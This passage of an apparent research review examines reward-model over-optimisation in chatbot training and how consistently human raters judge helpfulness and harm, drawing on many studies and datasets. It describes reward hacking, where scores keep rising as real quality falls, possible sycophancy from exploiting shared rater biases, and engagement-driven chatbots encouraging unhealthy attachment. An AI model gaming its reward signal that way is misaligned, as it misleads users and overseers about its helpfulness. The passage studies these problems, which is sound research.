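$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero, the chatbot's starting quality, at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

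Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peaks. The distance penalty didn't give better answers at any given distance and worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random error can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit.

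This experiment fits the first explanation as well as the fourth, because it shows a learned substitute diverging from its standard. That standard was another model, so the experiment can't show whether human ratings fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose answers that only *appear* to be what they want, and that the experiment leaves this out. But a reward model trained on people's choices will also learn any errors they make consistently. More data should make it match the raters more closely, but should not correct those errors.

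### What later work changed

The same rise and fall occurs with several training methods. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same peak and decline with GRPO, a more recent reinforcement-learning algorithm.

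Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted distance, $D_{\text{KL}}$. Going further than about $\log M$ risks over-optimisation, meaning that the score goes on rising after quality has stopped improving. The theory treats training as picking the best of many random draws, as in the example of the 100 answers, where the winner's lead also grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

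Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. So a developer can't expect to make heavy optimisation safe just by buying more ratings.

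Another remedy is to keep collecting ratings of the chatbot's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Developers can also train more cautiously by assuming that the reward model may be wrong, but they can be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method of this kind reached a lower peak than ordinary training.

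### A test on real users

Meta has seen something similar with real people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers wanted to increase engagement but couldn't train on it directly, so they used reward models based mainly on which reply annotators chose as more engaging. They then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week.

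Before each release, Meta also checked how often a reward model rated the new version's replies higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65% of these comparisons on prompts from public users. Version 12 won 70.7%, but in the live test the share of users who engaged barely changed (+0.05%), and those who engaged did so 2.9% less. On prompts from internal testers, it had won only 43.7% of comparisons. Meta then set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, and the next three versions stayed below it and did better with users.

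One bad release is limited evidence, and version 12 differed from its predecessor in other ways, such as its heavy use of emojis. Still, the live test measured an outcome on people, which Gao and colleagues' experiment did not.

Engagement is a stand-in for whether users benefit, and chatbot developers have known for years that it can mislead. Microsoft judged XiaoIce by the average number of turns in a conversation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) noted in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can raise this number in the short term. They averaged it over one to six months because they expected users to abandon a bot that kept giving such replies.

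But a long conversation isn't always a sign of loyalty. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the people who had the longest conversations with Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, came back less often. A long conversation isn't always good for the user, either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long on average. These are correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot trained for longer conversations could learn to encourage unhealthy attachment.

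### Moderate optimisation works

Optimising for an imperfect score often improves what the score is meant to measure, so Goodhart's law in its usual wording is too strong. Seven of Meta's eight public releases increased engagement, in the best cases by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at the app company Chai Research had a chatbot draft several replies and send the one that a reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users were still active a month later. The reward model had not been trained to predict retention, so the gain wasn't confined to the score.

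*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids that outcome and gives valuable results.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Meta could see the problem because it had a separate measure of what it wanted. A developer whose only measure of helpfulness is the human rating has no way to detect it.

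### Why reliable ratings would fail too

If the fourth explanation is right, even reliable ratings of helpfulness will become less accurate the more strongly they are optimised. Light training on the ratings should make assistants better, but heavier training should widen the gap between how helpful they seem and how helpful they are, and eventually make them worse. The optimisation can come from training, which might produce sycophancy, or from companies competing for places on a public leaderboard.

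High agreement among raters wouldn't prevent this. Screening out careless raters doesn't remove a bias that all raters share, and a reward model can easily learn that bias because it is consistent.

To test the prediction, researchers could compare lightly and heavily trained versions of the same assistant on both their ratings and something the raters didn't judge, such as the accuracy of their factual claims. If ratings keep rising while accuracy levels off or falls, that would be good evidence for the fourth explanation. If the two rise together even under heavy training, the assistant has probably not yet learned to gain higher ratings by exploiting raters' mistakes.

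## Do raters agree with each other, and with themselves, on helpfulness and harm?

To decide between the second and third explanations, researchers need to know how often raters agree with themselves as well as with each other. They have published many figures on agreement between raters, but few on self-agreement.

### Agreement on helpfulness

For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid workers read two summaries of an online post and picked the better one. Two workers agreed 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the disagreement wasn't limited to hired workers. The researchers' agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. It reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with each other.

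That last figure supports the second explanation. If colleagues can settle nearly all their disagreements by talking, in most cases one of them had probably missed something. But colleagues may defer to each other, and a summary has a clearer purpose than most chatbot answers.

OpenAI then collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that answered all kinds of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the workers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who hadn't taken the screening test OpenAI used to select the first, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening may have improved the ratings in other ways, but these figures don't show that it raised agreement.

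Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is roughly ±5 points. They called this agreement poor. They had selected workers for writing quality, not for agreement, and they suspected that the comparisons were unrepresentative because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them. Some of the disagreement probably came from mistakes, since workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

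Agreement hasn't clearly improved since then. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, but agreement looks lower in other datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair of answers, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

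Raters seem to agree less on better answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two Korean speakers scored each answer using detailed criteria. They gave the same score 52% of the time and differed by at least two points 17% of the time. They agreed most often on the worst answers and least often on the best. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted workers' choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. The third explanation predicts this, because two good answers are more likely to be good in different ways. But they are also likely to be closer in quality, so even raters who share a standard would find them hard to tell apart.

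### How filtering raises agreement

Some published figures are much higher because developers calculated them after removing disagreements. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers and their contractor clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer. It reached 0.791 after they also dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining ratings differed by more than two points. Altogether they discarded about half of the ratings.

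The same project also asked raters to compare the two answers on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that filtering alone raised kappa on this scale from 0.489 to 0.843. Kappa rose to 0.878 when pairs with an average preference close to zero were also removed. The 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also comes from filtered data. That dataset has over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people, including specialists in science and programming.

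Such a figure can be high even when the raters choose at random. Suppose five people choose between answers A and B by tossing coins. At least three of the coins must match, so a researcher who keeps the three most similar votes will find perfect agreement on every pair, although nobody has read the answers. Keeping the most similar votes also inflates agreement in NVIDIA's data, but less so, where the scale has six steps and many pairs had fewer than five raters.

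Filtering may still help to train a reward model, although OpenAI's summarization team found that leaving out workers with poor agreement didn't improve theirs. Filtering is a bigger problem for anyone trying to find out why raters disagree. Wang and colleagues say a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. Their filter removes both kinds of pair, so it also removes the evidence that could separate the second explanation from the third.

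### Agreement on harm

Raters sometimes agree more about harm than about helpfulness. This was true of the students who compared answers for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, and of the three people who judged an AI agent's actions for *Athena* (2024). *Athena* attributes the difference to the lack of a shared definition of helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), though, crowdworkers agreed slightly less on safety than on helpfulness. They agreed least when they made a single choice covering both. That fits the third explanation, since a combined question leaves each worker to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

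Agreement on harm also varies widely within a single experiment. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 17 people rate 2,904 answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Four models gave the answers, in response to prompts that professional testers had written to provoke bad behaviour. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. Claude refused more often than the others, and over half of the disagreements about its answers were over whether an answer was a flat refusal or a harmless reply, so few of the raters in those disagreements can have thought the answer was dangerous.

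The team later added ratings of four newer models. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, report alpha alongside Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales. These are four of their eight models:

| Model | Raters gave the same score | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
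| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Agreement between raters, as measured by alpha, was much higher for Pixtral than for GPT-5, even though raters gave Pixtral's answers identical scores less often. This is probably because most ratings of GPT-5 and Claude were at the harmless end of the scale, which lowers alpha just as rare "harmful" labels lowered kappa in the first section. Alpha can therefore fall simply because assistants have become safer. It also depends on how the ratings are analyzed. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, alpha was 0.53 in the first paper and 0.28 in the second, apparently from the same ratings. The team may have changed how it counted refusals.

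Rules can reduce disagreement about harm, but people may not follow them. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote long definitions of three kinds of harm. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. Three people and three language models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) read the same definitions and judged whether the intent in each of 392 conversations was harmful. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous label:

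| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap for non-violent crime is large, at about 118 conversations against 33. The gap for harassment is only about two conversations, which could easily be chance. In cases where most people and most models disagreed, the researchers found that people often chose a related category, such as financial harm, or flagged a death threat that fell outside the definition because it had no identifiable target.

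The models were more consistent, but they may share mistakes from similar training. People who flag a vague death threat may also be closer than the document to what the public means by harm. The experiment is stronger evidence that the definition matters. When GPT-5.4 labelled the non-violent crime conversations under different definitions, including four published ones, the labels from any two definitions differed on 21 to 59% of the conversations. For hate speech, a narrower category, they differed on 2% or less.

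A narrow question can help raters agree, even without a 300-line document. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters checked whether an answer showed one specific fault, and they agreed well. The 468 crowdworkers who rated how well assistants supported users' agency for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) agreed much less. By contrast, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.97 among the scores that nine people gave to 300 answers.

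| Source and year | Raters | Helpfulness or overall quality | Harm or specific faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Paid workers | 72% | – |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Two groups of paid workers | 72.6% and 77.3% | – |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers against crowdworkers | 63% for both together | – |
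| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers | 69.0% (61.7% for one combined choice) | 66.5% |
| *RMB*, 2024 | Students | 70% | 86% |
| *Athena*, 2024 | Three people | Kappa 0.44 | Kappa 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Raters for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | Weighted kappa 0.27 and 0.39 | – |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Human annotators | Nearly 80% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Paid workers, including specialists | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering | – |
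| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | 468 crowdworkers, each against the others' average | Alpha 0.32 | – |
| Van Doren and Ford, 2025 | 17 trained raters | – | Alpha 0.80 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, 2026 | Six people, in pairs | – | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| Berlin and Swanda, 2026 | Three people | – | 80 to 98%, by category |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, 2026 | Nine people | Correlation 0.97 | – |

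The percentages for Berlin and Swanda are converted from their counts. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so 301 split votes per 1,000 mean that two raters agreed about 80% of the time. The other statistics are harder to convert. As James warns, scores from different measures aren't always comparable, and each depends on the task and the mix of labels. A correlation of 0.97, for instance, is possible even when one rater is consistently harsher than another, and is easier to reach when some answers are far worse than others.

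### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues read examples of disagreement from both datasets and sorted the causes into ten kinds. One example could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request had more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
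| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Whether an answer was safe | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse or comply | 5% | 4% |
| What the model could do | 4% | 4% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater error. In one pair, a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer responded to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Sensible people could plausibly disagree about which answer is better.

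But the researchers inferred these causes from the answers, without asking the raters. Many pairs of answers differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason the raters disagreed will often find one. To check this, someone could apply the same labels to pairs on which the raters agreed. If length looked like a possible cause of disagreement in 40% of those too, the figures in the table would explain very little. The three researchers who labelled the causes also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa just under 0.6).

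Raters can disagree because a request is ambiguous, not just because their tastes differ. When someone tells a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one rater may expect a description of the server and another may expect the chatbot to act like one. Both are guessing what the user wanted. The user could say which was right, so some of this disagreement would probably disappear if people rated answers to their own questions.

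### Noise or camps?

Suppose two raters agree on 63% of pairs. Mistakes could produce this figure, and so could stable differences in what people want.

Start with mistakes. Every pair has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it 75.5% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$$

The majority vote of five raters is right about 90% of the time, and that of eleven raters about 97%. A rater who has forgotten a pair and sees it again is effectively a new rater, so they make the same choice only 63% of the time.

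Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but that on every pair 75.5% of people firmly prefer one answer and 24.5% the other. Two people drawn at random still agree 63% of the time. A majority of five picks the more popular answer about 90% of the time, but that answer is worse for about a quarter of people, and more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the split. A rater who sees the pair again always makes the same choice.

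If each rater judges each pair only once, no amount of data can distinguish random errors from lasting differences of opinion. In OpenAI's summarization data, taking the majority view of three workers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. We would expect a rise to 78% either if everyone independently found the right answer 83% of the time, or if 83% of people preferred the same summary in every pair.

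Real raters probably have both stable preferences and lapses. Suppose a share $s$ of people lean towards one answer and the rest towards the other, and each person picks the answer they lean towards with probability $c$. A rater who judges the pair twice then agrees with themselves at a rate of $T = c^2 + (1-c)^2$. If two different raters agree at a rate of $B$, the size of the camps follows from

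$$(2s-1)^2 = \frac{2B-1}{2T-1}$$

With agreement between raters fixed at 63%, self-agreement would imply the following:

| Self-agreement | Rater picks the answer they lean towards | Larger camp |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 76% | 100% |
| 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 80% | 89% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 76% |

This assumes that both camps are equally consistent and that a rater's lapses on two occasions are independent. The lapses often won't be independent, because a rater who doesn't know that a claim is false will probably miss it both times. High self-agreement could therefore mean that raters want different things, or that some of them know something the others don't.

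### What happens when people rate an answer twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test of whether raters agree with themselves. Participants compared two answers to a question they had asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal details about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

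If raters elsewhere were this inconsistent, 63% agreement between them would imply that about 92% shared the same underlying preference on the average pair of responses. Most of the disagreement would then come from raters being inconsistent with themselves, which is evidence against the view that disagreements mostly reflect firm personal preferences. Ambiguous requests are also unlikely to explain the inconsistency, because the participants had written the questions themselves.

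The evidence is thin, though. Even if we treat the 75 judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57 to 79%, and the difference between the "much" and "slightly" groups could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be weak preferences that faded rather than reversed. Both answers came from the same model, so they may have been unusually close in quality.

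People can be more consistent when they judge similarity rather than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, and their scores were highly stable when they saw the same pairs again after a delay, in reverse order.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two larger datasets of existing 0-to-100 ratings for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' answers, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

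The PRISM figure is an imperfect measure of self-agreement. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have had a good reason to change the score. The summary statistics are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 59 points or more on average, but the 44 cases the researchers studied most closely differed by 35.

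In those 44 cases, the prompt, answer and model were all the same. The researchers classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real preference. The 44 cases had already been chosen for inconsistency, and the 25 make up less than 4% of the 683 pairs. To class them, the researchers relied on their own view of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

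The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 raters but only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a consistent rater could well give them different scores. In the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Such cases are hard to explain as reasonable changes of mind, but three pairs are too few to estimate how common they are.

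### Does the inconsistency matter?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms wasn't random, so it wouldn't average out. The more consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

At least part of this may have a less worrying explanation. Someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency tends to keep harsh raters, whether or not they judge better. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. Comparing the filter with random removal, and using a measure of consistency that accounts for scores bunched at the ends of the scale, would show how much of the 18.6% these two effects explain. Ghafouri and colleagues leave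 open whether filtering produces better reward models.

The researchers also answer the objection that inconsistent raters just weren't paying attention. They point to raters who passed attention checks, and note that the inconsistencies depended on the wording and type of content. They also found that demographic, political, psychological and behavioural traits explained little about who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen such people out in advance. These findings weaken the simplest form of the second explanation, that a few bad raters spoil the data. But a person can pass an attention check and still skim a long answer, and clearer questions might help even if screening doesn't.

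Some statisticians would prefer to keep every rating and fit a model that allows for unreliable raters and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could describe the inconsistencies, but argue that different causes still need different remedies. This seems right, but researchers would have to identify the causes first, and the existing repeat ratings are too few and too messy for that.

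Better data wouldn't be expensive. Meta used over a million comparisons to train Llama 2, as Wang and colleagues note, and repeating one in a thousand comparisons in a dataset that size would give about 1,000 repeats. The standard error of self-agreement would be about 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few people supplied most of the repeats. Several raters should judge each pair, and the same people should judge it again at least a week later, with the answers in the opposite order and their earlier choices hidden. Researchers could then measure how often raters agree with each other and with themselves on the same pairs, which none of these studies did for preferences.

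Some pairs should contain a known factual error, to show how often raters make the same mistake twice. When raters repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, they should read each other's reasons and choose again. If most of them then agree, as OpenAI's researchers did after discussing their summaries, they had probably missed something. If they understand each other's reasons and still choose differently, they want different things from an assistant.

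## Does the result depend on who does the rating?

Two groups of raters can disagree about many individual answers and still rank the chatbots in the same order, because a ranking averages over thousands of answers. They can also agree on which chatbot is best even though it suits one group much better than the other. A company that collects ratings from one group therefore can't assume that other people would agree with those raters about individual answers, agree with their ranking of the models, or be happy with a model trained on their ratings, and the evidence differs for each of these three assumptions.

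### Judging the same conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more safety ratings per conversation than the usual three to five. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced mix of raters, 123 people in the US each judged all 350 conversations. In every conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

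Groups of raters sometimes differed sharply. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of racist violence in the US plausibly explains the gap. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone would probably produce a gap as large in a few of the 350 conversations.

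To look for patterns across all the DICES ratings, including a larger set from the US and India, Homan and colleagues fitted a model of roughly this form:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + a_{\text{rater}} + c_{\text{conversation}} + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the individual rater's strictness, $c$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to people in general, and the $X$ terms stand for the rater's race, gender, age and education, and the phase of data collection. Adding the $X$ terms increased the share of variation in ratings that the model explained from 58.8% to 60.4%.

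Groups may account for more than 1.6% of the variation, because the smaller model already gives each rater their own level of strictness, which includes any strictness they share with their group. The $X$ terms explained about 28% by themselves, or 30% when the effects of race could vary with the other traits. But those terms include the phase of data collection, which had the largest effect of all, and the phases used different raters and partly different conversations. So group membership probably accounts for well under 28%, though these figures don't show how far under.

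Low agreement within groups also suggests that group membership doesn't explain most of the disagreement between raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. Yet agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups.

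Even a consistent difference between groups may not reflect a difference in values. Conservatives may have used a lower standard for calling an answer emotionally aware, or may have understood the term differently, which is the problem Ghafouri and colleagues raise about "helpful".

### Do the models change places?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 each meant to represent the UK and the US. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would matter less.

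The researchers ranked the models by simulating a random walk that tends to move from a model to the ones that beat it. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on that model. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

Some of these dramatic shifts may be noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models had fairly similar scores, so small changes in the sample could easily reorder them. Only about 900 participants came from outside the UK and US samples, and they were spread across the world's other regions, so many of the regional rankings probably rest on not much more than 100 people each.

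People in different groups also talked about different things. Older participants, for instance, asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. The topic itself affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. But Kirk and colleagues found that people still disagreed when they had asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, so topics can't explain all of the disagreement.

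*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models, two at a time, in conversations on topics of their own choice. The researchers work at Prolific, the company whose platform supplied the raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model on the study's measure. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and between the same age groups in the UK it fell from second to tenth.

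The age effect looks real. Each group made roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, so sampling noise should have moved the ranks by similar amounts for age, politics and ethnicity, but age moved them about twice as much as the other two. This experiment has the same weakness as PRISM, though, because the age effect may only reflect older people choosing different topics.

The statistical model that Petrova and colleagues used helps to explain why the leader can hold its place while others move. It is the Bradley–Terry model with ties and group effects:

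$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad \eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + g$$

The difference $\theta_A - \theta_B$ is A's general lead over B, $g$ is the extra lead that the rater's group gives to A, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Suppose $\nu = 0.22$, so that equal models tie in about 10% of comparisons, and $g = -0.1$, so that the group leans towards B. If A's general lead is 0.3, the group still chooses A 54% of the time and B 36%. If the lead is only 0.05, the group chooses B more often than A. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so mild differences in taste could reorder them.

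Dividing raters into subgroups also quickly leaves too little data for each one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses 174,000 votes from the same project and selects 15 models so that each group has enough comparisons between them. The smallest ethnic group still had only 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs. If 55% of a group prefers model A, a majority of 13 randomly chosen members will choose model B 36% of the time. Counting how often two groups' majorities differ would therefore exaggerate how much the groups disagree, unless researchers correct for this sampling error.

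### Low agreement with a stable order

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three models with 175 prompts about disability. Some were hostile and others were everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Four annotators with experience of disability rated how harmful each prompt was. Some annotators were much harsher than others, but they ranked the 12 categories of harm in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). Pairs of annotators also judged whether each model response was harmful, and their agreement was low (an average kappa of 0.31).

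The two numbers come from different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. The category ranking averages over at least ten prompts per category, while kappa measures agreement on single responses. Harmful responses were also fairly rare. The annotators agreed that about 67 of the 525 responses were harmful and 315 were safe, and they disagreed on 143, so raw agreement was 73%. Pooling these counts gives a kappa of about 0.30, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels, is about 0.55.

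The paper also reports that each annotator gave their highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. This is hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful responses most often, then Grok-3, then Phi-4, whether Kim and colleagues counted only the responses on which annotators agreed or had a fifth person settle the rest. Including the disputed responses did change the rates a good deal, raising Llama's from 25.8% to 32.0%. A company choosing between these models by harm rate would have made the same choice under both counts, but one that required a rate below 30% would have accepted Llama only under the first. The comparison doesn't test a new pool of raters, because both counts rely mostly on the same four people, and all the authors were annotators.

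Chatbots also kept much the same order across groups of raters in the Alexa Prize and ConvAI2, as the second explanation predicts.

### Raters can only choose from what they see

Different groups may also agree because they haven't been shown the answers they would disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by surveying 15,000 people, recruited to represent the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had chosen three of the answers to express different values. For someone struggling with a loss, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice.

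The researchers scored answers on each value dimension as 1 at one end, 0.5 in the middle and 0 at the other end. Each person's score was the average for the answers they chose. In every country, most people scored near the middle, but many scored well above or below it, so you could infer fairly little about a person's preferred answers from their country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. Almost all the English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

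The researchers picked these answers to bring out differences, so the survey can't show how often people disagree about ordinary answers. But it does show how a preference dataset can hide disagreement. When models produced four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. If every answer to a grieving user is secular, then religious and secular raters can only choose between them on other grounds, such as clarity, and may well agree.

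Asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can measure how much they disagree. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

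### Would one group's model suit another?

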